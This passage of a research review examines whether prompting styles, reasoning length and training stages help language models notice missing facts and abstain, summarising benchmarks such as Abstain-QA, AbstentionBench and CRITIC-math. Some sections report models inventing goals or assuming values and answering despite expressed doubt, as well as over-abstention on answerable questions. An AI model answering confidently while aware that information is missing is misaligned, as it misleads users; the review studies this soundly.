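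(x − r) + r = 3 + 5, so x = 8

Whether models carry out such checks in practice is a question for experiments.

### Working backwards from the question

Liu and colleagues tested a prompt that directs the model to check for missing information. Their method, which they call reverse thinking, starts from the goal:

1. Identify what the question asks for.
2. List everything needed to work it out.
3. Mark each item as available in the text, derivable from it, or missing.
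4. If any item is missing, report the problem as incomplete and name the item.

For the apples, the list includes the number given away, which is in the text, and the number left, which the model should mark as missing.

To make the test problems, annotators removed essential facts from existing ones. One original states that Trent is 5 years older than Jane, that Jane is 3 years younger than Quinn and that Quinn is 30, and asks for Trent's age. The incomplete version leaves out Quinn's age. There were 105 problems based on GSM8K, 52 of them incomplete, and 101 harder ones based on MATH, 39 of them incomplete. The table shows the percentage that each model classified correctly, before and after adding the reverse-thinking prompt:

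| Model and problems | Incomplete | Complete | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, GSM8K | 30.77 → 82.69 | 58.49 → 62.26 | 44.76 → 72.38 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MATH | 20.51 → 58.97 | 80.65 → 75.81 | 57.42 → 69.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3, GSM8K | 84.62 → 92.31 | 77.36 → 96.23 | 80.95 → 94.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3, MATH | 60.53 → 79.36 | 82.26 → 98.39 | 73.27 → 87.13 |
| GPT-5, GSM8K | 90.38 → 94.23 | 96.23 → 98.11 | 93.33 → 96.19 |
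| GPT-5, MATH | 61.54 → 76.92 | 93.55 → 98.39 | 81.19 → 90.10 |

The prompt helped every model, and the weakest one most, but GPT-3.5 became slightly worse at recognising complete MATH problems, misjudging 15 of 62 instead of 12. The samples are small, and GPT-5 caught only six more incomplete MATH problems with the prompt. DeepSeek-V3's reported score of 79.36% on incomplete MATH problems also looks wrong, because its overall score of 87.13% implies that it caught about 69% of them.

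The experiment supports the general claim less than these gains suggest. With or without the new prompt, the models had to say whether information was missing. The results therefore show how well a model answers that question, but a model that answers it well might still overlook a gap while trying to solve a problem. The paper's criticism also covers trees, but its tables contain no Tree of Thoughts run.

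GPT-5 scored 93.33% on the GSM8K problems without the method, which is also hard to reconcile with an inherent weakness. It normally writes out hidden reasoning before it answers, and in this test it usually recognised missing information when asked about it.

It is also unclear which part of the prompt helped. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on the MATH problems with each component of the prompt removed in turn. Without the step that extracts the necessary conditions, the model still identified 51.28% of the incomplete problems, compared with 58.97% for the full method and 20.51% for forward reasoning alone. Most of the gain also remained when any other component was removed. A detailed prompt about completeness may be useful even if it does not make the model reason strictly backwards.

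Their formal guarantee is also weaker than it looks. If the model identifies what is needed with accuracy α and checks the text with accuracy β, they expect it to find at least a share αβ of the missing items, or 81% if both accuracies are 90%. They also put the probability of a false alarm at no more than (1 − α)(1 − β), which is zero when α = 1. But a model that lists everything needed perfectly could still overlook a number in the text and report it as missing.

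Reverse thinking is a series of written steps, so it is a chain of thought with different instructions. It used about 2.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. The results suggest that what the model is told to write about matters a good deal for detecting missing information, but they don't show whether the structure of the reasoning matters.

### Direct tests of trees and graphs

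No published study appears to test Graph of Thoughts on problems with missing information. None seems to test whether a model using Yao's Tree of Thoughts notices, without being told, that a problem is incomplete.

Two experiments come fairly close to testing this view. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 ask questions to identify an object, a disease or a fault from a known list of possibilities. The original Tree of Thoughts succeeded less often than a direct prompt on all five datasets, and chain-of-thought prompting did worse still. *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used detective cases, situation puzzles and number guessing, and found that Tree of Thoughts gave no consistent improvement. In both experiments the model knew from the start that it had to gather information, so they tested how well it chose questions, not whether it could detect that information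 was missing.

The closest test of detection involves models that carry out requests by calling software tools. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Ask*, gave models faulty instructions, such as a request to set an alarm that did not mention a time. They compared a chain of thought with a depth-first tree search over possible tool calls. They then added an instruction to check, before each call, whether the user had supplied everything needed and to ask if not. The table shows how often each model asked the right question when key information was missing:

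| Model | Chain | Tree | Chain, told to check | Tree, told to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74% | 64% | 74% | 88% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 82% | 94% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 58% | 90% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44% | 42% | 70% | 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22% | 62% | 86% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% | 26% | 54% | 52% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 0% | 78% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 2% | 80% | 86% |

Tree search made little difference by itself, as the critics would expect. On average, the models asked the right question 38% of the time with a chain and 42% with a tree, and Gemini accounts for all of that difference. Adding the instruction to check roughly doubled both averages, to about 78%.

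The results also count against the claim that a chain cannot detect missing information. GPT-4 asked the right question 74% of the time with a plain chain of thought and no instruction to check for missing information. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, almost never asked without that instruction but did so about 80% of the time with it, so they could detect that information was missing.

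Missing information is easier to detect in this setting than in a word problem, because a tool's description lists the information it requires. An alarm tool has a field for the time, and the model can see that it has nothing to put there. The tree also differs from Yao's method, since its branches are sequences of tool calls instead of partial solutions scored for their promise. Every instruction in the main test was faulty, so these figures don't measure how often a model would ask unnecessary questions about a clear request. Wang, Shi and colleagues tested clear instructions separately and report that the added check did not reduce performance on them.

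## The view that step-by-step prompts help a model see what it lacks

The argument for step-by-step prompts is that they make a model name the quantities it needs, such as the number of apples John has left. If the model then writes that this number is missing, it is more likely to conclude that there is not enough information. A model that answers immediately skips the steps where it could have written that the number was missing.

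A chain of thought can help a model see what it lacks even if it does not always lead the model to abstain. Once the model has written down what it lacks, an instruction to check for missing facts can lead it to abstain or ask for them. That would fit the tool-calling tests by Wang, Shi and colleagues, in which such an instruction roughly doubled how often models asked the right question.

In *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), models started with a patient's age, sex and main complaint, and could ask questions before choosing an answer. In one case, a model wrote that the patient had listed current medications but had not mentioned any history of liver disease or allergies. It rated itself "somewhat unconfident" and asked about yellowing skin, abdominal pain and dark urine.

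Writing out reasons made GPT-3.5's confidence ratings lower and more accurate. But Li and colleagues conclude that the reasons led to better questions without improving the model's judgement of when to ask. GPT-3.5 got 45.6% of cases right from the initial information alone and 42.2% when it was simply given the option of asking questions. The best version reached 50.2% by writing out reasons, rating its confidence on a five-point scale and averaging three ratings. With the full patient record, the model scored 55.8%.

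### Steps and instructions in Abstain-QA

In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) varied the step-by-step prompt and the instruction to abstain separately. Their test, Abstain-QA, has 2,900 multiple-choice questions, each with five options, including "I Don't Know/None of the above". They made half of the questions unanswerable by replacing the correct option with a plausible wrong one.

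Six models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, answered every question under three task prompts. The plain prompt asked for the number of an option and forbade explanation. A second prompt also asked for a confidence score from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a score of 3 or less as abstention. The chain-of-thought prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

Each prompt came in three strengths. The standard version only offered the "I don't know" option. A stronger version warned that wrong answers could do great harm and told the model to choose that option at the slightest doubt. The most extreme version added that the user would go to prison for mistakes. This last version can't isolate the effect of the steps because its wording differs between prompts. In the plain prompt, it also forbids the model from solving the problem step by step.

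The table shows averages over the six models, calculated from the published results, for 1,000 questions from MMLU and 900 about the scales of South Indian classical music. Half of each set is unanswerable, so the over-abstention rate is twice the overall abstention rate minus the recall. All figures are percentages:

| Prompt | MMLU, recall | MMLU, over-abstention | Music, recall | Music, over-abstention |
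|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 16.0 | 3.8 | 16.3 | 4.2 |
| Steps | 29.2 | 7.4 | 42.1 | 28.4 |
| Plain, told to abstain if in doubt | 38.6 | 15.6 | 38.3 | 18.3 |
| Steps, told to abstain if in doubt | 54.2 | 23.9 | 63.7 | 46.2 |

On MMLU, step-by-step prompting alone raised recall by 13 points and the instruction alone raised it by 23. Together they raised it by 38, slightly more than the sum. The instruction was less selective, since it raised over-abstention by 12 points while the steps raised it by less than four. Much of the 12-point increase came from Mistral 7B, which abstained on 57% of the answerable questions when given the instruction.

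Step-by-step prompts raised recall on MMLU for all six models when there was no instruction. GPT-4 Turbo's recall rose from 26.0% to 39.4%, and the share of answerable questions it got right rose from 77.0% to 80.8%. Asking for a confidence score barely helped, with an average recall of 17.9%, so the gain came from the written reasoning rather than from asking the model for something extra.

Combining steps with the instruction can make a model abstain too often, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did on MMLU. Its recall reached 65.4%, the highest of the six, but it also abstained on 42% of the answerable questions. It answered 42.8% of the answerable questions correctly, down from 63.6% with steps alone.

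### What the multiple-choice questions measure

These results refute the claim that written steps can never help a model abstain. They are weaker evidence about whether steps help a model notice missing facts, because the unanswerable questions in Abstain-QA leave out the correct option but keep all the facts. One MMLU question asks for the longest side of an 8.5-by-11-inch sheet of paper after two folds, and the answer is 5.5 inches. If 5.5 were not among the options, a model that calculated it would see that none of them fits. Steps would then help the model abstain simply because they help it calculate. In the shortened apples problem, correct calculation doesn't produce an answer to compare with anything.

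The music questions mostly involve knowledge gaps. With a step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 Turbo abstained on 40% of the answerable ones, up from 8%. The share it got wrong fell by 24 points and the share it got right fell by eight, so most of the extra abstentions replaced mistakes. The measure counts them all as over-abstention, but a user would probably prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer.

A visible option to abstain also makes abstaining easier, because a model that has doubts only needs to select it. In ordinary use, the model has to abstain without being offered the option. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested the option's effect on medical exam questions. They had GPT-4.1-mini remove details needed for the answer, and added an option to abstain to some versions. Adding the option increased the models' uncertainty much more than removing the details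 did. However, they measured uncertainty by how many options a model could not rule out, and an extra option can increase that number by itself.

This test is closer to the case of the dog's missing weight, because the removed details were facts about the patient. Chain-of-thought prompting made almost no difference to how often the models abstained. Human annotators reviewed a sample of the altered cases and judged that abstaining was medically appropriate in 78% of them. The models were given the option to abstain, but took it in only 13% of the cases where the annotators judged it appropriate.

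### Breaking a question into parts

Another way to reveal a gap in a model's knowledge is to ask about each part of a question separately. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026), using 1,433 factual questions and nine models that had no access to outside sources. For example, finding the founding member of the European Union with the northernmost capital takes three steps: list the founding members, find their capitals and compare the capitals' latitudes. The models answered each question directly, with all the sub-questions in one prompt, and with one sub-question per call.

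The sub-questions greatly improved the accuracy of the weaker models. On the Bamboogle set, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 45.5% to 72.4% when one prompt contained all the sub-questions. The strongest models gained little or got worse. On MuSiQue, a harder set, GPT-5.1 went from 53.9% to 54.3%, and fell to 46.1% with one sub-question per call.

In one example, a sub-question did expose a gap in the model's knowledge. When asked who the father of Anwer Ali's father was, Gemini 2.5 Pro replied "the grandfather of Anwer Ali". When the plan's first sub-question was who Anwer Ali's father was, it wrote "Unknown", despite an instruction in the prompt to always give its best answer.

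Because of that instruction, the researchers did not rely on the models to abstain. They compared the direct answer with the one from the sub-questions and replaced the direct answer with "I don't know" if the two disagreed. They judged this rule by its F1 score, which combines the share of wrong answers caught with the share of abstentions that were justified. The rule scored higher than asking the model whether it was sure in 16 of 18 comparisons. For Llama on Bamboogle, F1 rose from 0.51 to 0.92, and the share of wrong answers caught rose from 37% to 90%.

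When a model is usually wrong, these scores make the rule look better than it is. Qwen3-8B answered 88% of the Bamboogle questions incorrectly, so a rule that always abstained would have scored close to the 0.93 that Madhwal and colleagues report. With GPT-5.1, which was right 85% of the time, the rule abstained on 63% of the questions the model got wrong, and 86% of its abstentions were on questions the model got wrong.

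The rule also beat a vote among direct answers. On MuSiQue, comparing the direct answer with the one reached through sub-questions caught 59% of GPT-5.1's errors. Abstaining when seven direct answers produced no majority caught only 5%, because the model tended to repeat the same wrong answer. But the rule also fails when both methods lead to the same mistake. On the CRAG dataset, GPT-5.1 often repeated its errors under both methods, and asking the model whether it was sure worked better, scoring 0.66 against the rule's 0.53.

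The study does not test how models handle missing information. The researchers removed underspecified questions and checked every list of sub-questions by hand, so the models never had to work out which facts they needed. A list for the apples problem would include "How many apples does John have left?", which would expose the gap, but someone has to write that list, and the prompt would still require a number.

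### Missing pages and obscured images

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) took 2,079 questions, some of them exam questions with pictures and the rest about long documents. They made 942 unanswerable, for example by masking part of a picture, hiding pages or changing the question. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, an open-weight model that accepts images. The ordinary prompts did not offer an "I don't know" option.

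The plain prompt asked for a brief explanation, and another prompt asked for careful step-by-step reasoning. The warning was the extreme one from Abstain-QA, including the threat of prison. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained:

| Model and test | Plain | Steps | Confidence score | Plain, with warning | Steps, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
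| Claude, pictures | 1.2 | 1.6 | 26.6 | 41.7 | 47.6 |
| GPT-5, pictures | 4.9 | 4.8 | 39.0 | 37.2 | 39.8 |
| Qwen, pictures | 4.0 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 18.2 | 17.4 |
| Claude, documents | 17.0 | 15.7 | 52.8 | 71.2 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5, documents | 2.0 | 0.6 | 58.6 | 53.5 | 51.4 |
| Qwen, documents | 3.6 | 4.8 | 13.6 | 37.9 | 35.8 |

Without the warning, asking for steps changed recall by less than two points in every row, even though the prompt told the models to avoid unsupported assumptions. The warning alone added 14 to 54 points. Several factors may explain the contrast with Abstain-QA. The plain prompt here already allowed some explanation, GPT-5 reasons before it answers anyway, and the models had no option to select when in doubt.

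The confidence scores suggest that GPT-5 often detected a problem and answered anyway. With the plain prompt, it abstained on 2% of the unanswerable document questions. When it also had to rate its confidence, and ratings of 3 or less were counted as abstentions, that figure rose to 58.6%, while accuracy on the answerable questions fell by only about one point. The result is probably somewhat optimistic because the cut-off was chosen using the same test questions.

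Another prompt told Claude to identify what evidence was present and what was missing before deciding whether to answer. On the picture questions, this raised recall to 62.8%, with 64.3% of the answerable questions correct. Both figures were higher than with the plain prompt with the warning, which got 59.7% correct. On documents, recall reached 82.8%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell to 46.4%, from 67.3% with the plain prompt. Using a second model call to check the first answer had a similar effect, with recall of 85.2% and accuracy of 46.2%.

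This works better when the gap is easier to see. With steps and the warning, Claude abstained on 86.4% of the document questions whose evidence was hidden or erased, but on only 37.6% of those where an added note contradicted the evidence. With pictures, it caught 78.5% of the questions rewritten to ask for something the image could not show, but only 26.2% of those with part of the image missing. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that a coherent question and a few surviving fragments make the model more likely to attempt an answer.

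A model can fail to notice that information is missing when the question supplies a number in its place. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) gives the example of a passage about the Normans that does not say how many settlements they controlled. Asked for the number, a model replies that the passage doesn't give it. If the question states that there were 12 settlements of 400 people and asks for the total, the model calculates 4,800. On GSM8K problems, four models objected to unsupported facts 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the calculation could use them. Madiraju acknowledges that accepting such a figure may be reasonable, since the question supplied it. But a prompt intended to correct the behaviour lowered accuracy by 22 points without improving detection.

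### What remains of "none"

Chain-of-thought prompting sometimes helps, so the claim that none of the three methods does is too strong. Reasoning in steps raised recall in Abstain-QA without any instruction to abstain, and it led to better questions in *MediQ*. The claim is much better supported for an ordinary prompt to solve a problem step by step when a needed fact is missing. Such prompts made almost no difference in the medical and multimodal tests.

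An instruction about missing evidence works much better, and it can take the form of a chain. *AbstentionBench* likewise found that a carefully written system prompt increased abstention, and Gu and colleagues compare their training method with a baseline in which the model checks whether a question is answerable before solving it. The same instruction could go into the prompts that write or score thoughts in a tree or graph. No experiment here tested that, so it is unknown whether branching or merging would make the check more reliable or reduce the number of good answers lost to it.

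## Does more reasoning help a model stop when facts are missing?

Most experiments since 2025 have found that more reasoning does not make models abstain more often, and several found that it makes them abstain less often. These experiments compare reasoning models with the models they came from, or raise the limit on how long they can reason. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, which gives them many more chances to notice a missing fact than the fairly short steps in the medical and multimodal tests. Asking for those steps made almost no difference to how often models abstained.

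### The questions in AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues put together 20 datasets, most from a shortlist of 82, with over 35,000 questions in total. Some questions are answerable. The others lack context, have an unclear intent, rest on a false premise, depend on recent events, ask for an opinion or have no known answer. The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama.

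They made three of the datasets themselves from GSM8K, the mathematics questions in MMLU and the science questions in GPQA. A program selected the questions that had text before the final question, then made a second copy of each without that text. The apples problem would become "How many apples did he originally have?" This gap is much more obvious than one missing number, so these datasets are a fairly easy test of detecting missing facts. The collection also includes word problems that annotators had made unanswerable with smaller changes.

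A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention. The researchers labelled 300 responses by hand, used half of them to improve the judge's prompt and tested it on the rest. The judge agreed with the human labels 88% of the time and identified 83% of the abstentions. GPT-4o agreed slightly more often but identified only 77% of the abstentions. The judge's prompt also included a label stating whether the model should abstain on that question. The prompt warned that this label could be wrong, but the label may still have influenced some verdicts.

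### Reasoning models and the models they came from

Two of the reasoning models have a public counterpart without the reasoning training. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B comes from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 comes from Qwen2.5 32B. Each reasoning model had up to 4,000 tokens for its reasoning and another 4,000 for its answer, and the judge read only the answer. The table shows averages over the datasets:

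| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B | 80% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |

Reasoning training lowered recall by 20 points in one pair and 28 in the other. Kirichenko and colleagues report the average drop as 24%, but it is 24 percentage points. In relative terms, the models lost about a third of their abstentions. Recall also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training focuses on.

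The comparison measures the effect of training a model to reason at length. It does not isolate the effect of written steps, because ordinary models of this generation also tend to write steps on reasoning problems. That may be why it does not contradict Abstain-QA, where a step-by-step prompt made ordinary models abstain more often.

The result for o1 fits this pattern less well, because its recall equals Llama 3.3's and is only three points below GPT-4o's. OpenAI has not released a version of o1 without the reasoning training, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the training lowered its recall. But a model can evidently reason at length and abstain about as often as one without that training.

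Making models larger did not help either. Llama 3.1 had a recall of 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. Recall also varied between datasets, from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknowable answers to close to zero on medical questions from MediQ with all the patient's details removed.

### Longer reasoning in the same model

Training changes many things about a model, so varying reasoning length within one model is a cleaner test. Kirichenko and colleagues interrupted s1.1 after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens of reasoning and made it write its final answer. Accuracy rose with the number of tokens, but recall did not improve on the GSM8K questions and fell on the word problems with smaller changes.

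The DeepSeek model behaved similarly on the GPQA and MMLU questions. On the easier mathematics questions, it often finished reasoning in under 512 tokens, so raising the limit made little difference.

With o1, the experimenters could only choose between three levels of "reasoning effort". These are its recall figures:

| Reasoning effort | GPQA | GSM8K | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63% | 96% | 71% |
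| Medium (default) | 78% | 95% | 70% |
| High | 60% | 95% | 68% |

Recall does not increase steadily with effort on any of the three sets. The default setting, which the paper describes as the best for abstention, has the highest recall only on GPQA. On the other two sets, recall is highest at low effort, but by a margin too small to matter. The rise and fall on GPQA is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not disclose how the setting works.

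### The effect of each training stage

To find out where the loss comes from, Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. It starts from a Llama 3.1 base model, which only predicts text. The model then imitates example answers, learns from pairs in which one answer is preferable, and finally gets rewards for answers that a program can check. Average recall changed as follows:

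| After this stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 49% |
| Example answers | 43% | 57% |
| Preferred answers | 53% | 67% |
| Checkable rewards | 51% | 66% |

Recall fell at the last stage, which is consistent with rewarding correct answers discouraging abstention. But it fell by only one or two points, compared with 20 and 28 for the two reasoning models. On questions with missing context, most of the decline came earlier. The 8-billion-parameter model's recall fell sharply when it learned from example answers, possibly because those examples include few prompts with missing context. The overall gains may be slightly overstated, because the Tülu training data included questions from the same source as one of the test sets.

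Longer training on answerable problems can make a model worse at handling missing premises. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it lowered Qwen3-8B's score on this from 22.8 to 8.7.

*AbstentionBench* recovered some of the lost abstention with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question. The prompt tells the model to reply "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question is underspecified. It raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models with little loss of precision. The researchers doubt that it addresses what they call a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty. However, the prompt adds no facts about the question, so the models must already have had some ability to tell which questions called for abstention.

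### Early doubts and long answers

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines what reasoning models write when a fact is missing. One example is the question "What is the value of a?", given with no other information. DeepSeek-R1 generated thousands of tokens over several minutes, then answered 2.

They built four sets of flawed questions:

- 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b).
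- 300 short stories paired with a question from a different story, so that a text about cookies ends by asking how many pencils someone has.
- 582 GSM8K problems with one number removed.
- 58 competition problems from MATH with one necessary premise removed.

The GSM8K set is closest to the shortened apples problem. The table compares the average length of responses to the complete and incomplete versions, and gives the share of incomplete problems on which each model abstained:

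| Model | Tokens, complete | Tokens, incomplete | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| s1.1-32B | 1,896 | 5,024 | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The first three models are all versions of Qwen2.5-32B, and the two with reasoning training abstained much less often. All the reasoning models wrote at least twice as much when a number was missing, while the ordinary models wrote slightly less. Again o1 is an exception, with the highest abstention rate in the table, but it still failed to abstain on 44% of these problems. In *AbstentionBench*, it abstained on about 95% of the GSM8K questions that had all their context removed. The two tests used different judges, but the results suggest that a single missing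 number is much harder to catch than a complete lack of context.

The ordinary models abstained on at least 92% of the mismatched stories, o1 on 99% and s1.1 on 57%. Every model did badly on the competition problems. GPT-4o abstained on 15.4% of them and o1 on 30.8%, so reasoning may help when it takes real mathematics to see that something is missing. But there were only 58 problems, so the difference is about nine questions.

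Fan and colleagues then divided the reasoning on the GSM8K set into steps and had GPT-4o mark each step that expressed doubt about whether the question could be solved. GPT-4o judged each step three times, and they used the majority verdict to reduce errors.

| Model | Expressed doubt | First doubt, on average | Average number of steps | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | Step 2.0 | 54 | 16.5% |
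| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 83.3% | Step 3.9 | 55 | 24.6% |
| s1.1-32B | 100% | Step 1.6 | 80 | 16.0% |

The models usually expressed doubt within the first few steps and then wrote dozens more steps. They went back over the question, guessed what the user meant and tried different assumptions. DeepSeek-R1 used words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 45 times per incomplete problem, compared with four times per complete problem.

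These figures probably overstate how often the models recognised the gap. A passing doubt is weaker evidence of that than a conclusion that information is missing, and there is no matching figure for complete problems. If s1.1 also questions most problems it can solve, its 100% rate is little evidence that it recognises missing information. Gu and colleagues looked for recognition that information was missing and found it much less often in a related model.

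Models can also pick up this behaviour from very little training. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model, on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the undefined formulas. It then gave longer answers to GSM8K problems, especially when a number was missing, and abstained less often. DeepSeek-R1 had abstained on only 6% of those formulas, so nearly all 50 examples probably showed it failing to abstain.

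### Asking, or inventing a goal

An abstention rate does not measure whether a model asks for the missing fact. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* tested whether models ask, using CRITIC-math, a set of 1,311 incomplete problems. Some lack a premise, as in "A bicycle is traveling. What is the bicycle's speed expressed in inches per second?" Others lack a goal, as in "A bicycle is traveling at 20 feet per minute." DeepSeek-R1 produced the problems by splitting complete ones into parts, removing a part and rewriting the rest as natural text. It also checked whether the results were incomplete, and human reviewers looked at a sample.

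Five reasoning models got each problem twice, once by itself and once with an instruction to ask a clarifying question if they needed information. These are the percentages of problems based on MATH on which they asked:

| Model | Premise missing, alone | Premise missing, told to ask | Goal missing, alone | Goal missing, told to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.1 | 48.7 | 4.3 | 48.7 |
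| Qwen3-Plus | 21.6 | 51.6 | 35.5 | 58.1 |
| o3-mini | 27.4 | 50.7 | 19.2 | 35.0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 34.2 | 55.7 | 15.8 | 48.7 |
| Claude 3.7 | 33.7 | 53.4 | 12.0 | 44.9 |

The instruction roughly doubled how often the models asked about a missing premise. They rarely asked unnecessary questions, doing so on at most 2.5% of the complete problems from MATH and 8.3% of those from a harder set. Their questions about incomplete problems were mostly about the missing premise, but they still asked nothing on about half of those problems.

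The researchers also examined the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Plus when those models failed to ask. When a premise was missing, the models tried to fill the gap in about three quarters of the traces, for example by assuming a value. When the goal was missing, they invented one in over 90% of the traces. A model might decide that the user wanted the bicycle's speed in other units, then present the converted speed as the answer. The reasoning in these missing-goal cases was often no longer than for a complete problem, perhaps because the invented goals were easy to reach.

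Training on these problems helped, but including reasoning in the training reduced the benefit. The researchers took Qwen3-8B-Base, a model without reasoning training, and trained two copies on 10,800 DeepSeek-R1 responses. These were correct answers to complete problems and clarifying questions about incomplete ones. One copy learned only from the final responses and the other from the reasoning as well. The table gives their results on the MATH problems, along with those of the official reasoning version of Qwen3-8B:

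| Model | Asked, premise missing | Asked, goal missing | Asked, complete | Solved, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on responses only | 78.4% | 94.9% | 4.1% | 73.4% |
| Trained on reasoning and responses | 57.4% | 62.8% | 1.2% | 80.8% |
| Official reasoning version | 51.6% | 50.4% | 0.0% | 97.5% |

The first two rows are particularly useful to compare because the models share a starting point and a set of problems. Learning to write out the reasoning lowered the rate of asking by 21 points when a premise was missing and by 32 when the goal was missing. Bad examples can't explain the drop, since every reasoning trace about an incomplete problem in the training data ended with a question. But the model that didn't write out its reasoning also solved fewer complete problems, and on the harder set it asked an unnecessary question 13.2% of the time.

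### What the model represents but does not say

A written trace may leave out some of what a model has computed, so Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, examined the numbers inside the network as well as its text. They tested five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on SUM, a collection of flawed mathematics problems. They prompted the models to make no extra assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

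In one problem the user asks for the value of [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)] but never says what ⊗ means. One model wrote that the problem might not give enough information, then wondered whether the operation was associative, and went on like this until it ran out of tokens. Liu, Liu and colleagues call this "cognitive fixation". It was the most common outcome for the weaker models under a 10,000-token limit. The 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model abstained on 16.9% of the unanswerable problems, invented an answer to 27.8% and reached no conclusion on 55.3%. So a low abstention rate doesn't always mean that a model gave wrong answers.

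The researchers interrupted the failed attempts at various points, for example at the word "wait", and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had got stuck, it could correctly answer "I don't know" at one of these points. Most models could also explain what was wrong with many of the problems, although the prompt for this test asked them why the question was unanswerable, which revealed that it had no answer.

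For the internal evidence, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a layer's activations (the numbers it computes) while the model is reasoning. If x is the vector of activations at one token, the probe computes

p(x) = σ(θ · x)

where θ is a list of weights learned from 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers averaged this probability over the tokens written so far and classified the problem as unanswerable if the average was above 0.5. Random guessing would be right half the time. The probe's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, and for most of the models it was above 80% by the end.

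This result partly supports the view that reasoning helps, because the longer a model reasoned, the easier it was to tell from its activations whether the problem had an answer. But a classifier can find a pattern that the model never uses. By the end of the reasoning, the activations may also reflect hesitant wording that the model has already written, so the classifier may not be detecting anything beyond what the text already shows.

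The researchers then used the probe to intervene. When its estimate passed a threshold, a program inserted a warning that the question might lack information, told the model to stop if it was relying on unstated conditions, and ended the reasoning early. The table shows the percentages before and after this change:

| Model | Abstained | Invented an answer | No conclusion | Correct on answerable problems |
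|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 → 60.9 | 27.8 → 15.7 | 55.3 → 23.4 | 61.9 → 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 → 73.9 | 25.0 → 14.8 | 53.9 → 11.3 | 69.7 → 67.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 → 75.3 | 16.6 → 12.4 | 36.3 → 12.3 | 60.9 → 61.6 |

Ending the reasoning early without the warning worked less well. Qwen3-8B abstained on 59.2% of the unanswerable problems but invented answers to 30.3%, nearly twice as many as with no intervention. Cutting the reasoning short is therefore not enough by itself, since a model that has to stop may guess.

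### Failing to notice and failing to act

An abstention rate doesn't show whether a model overlooked a missing fact or noticed it and answered anyway, but the figures for expressed doubt give a rough idea of how common each case is.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model abstains only after expressing doubt. On the incomplete GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt about 95.5% and abstained on 16.5%, so it abstained on about 17% of the problems it doubted. If it doubted every problem and still abstained on the same share of them, its overall abstention rate would rise by less than one point. If it instead abstained whenever it expressed doubt, the rate would rise to 95.5%.

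Acting on every doubt would also make the model abstain on questions it could answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues let their judge count uncertainty in the reasoning as abstention, recall rose but precision fell. Precision fell most for models such as s1.1, whose training encourages them to write "Wait" and criticise their own work. A useful model has to distinguish a missing fact from a doubt that further calculation will settle.

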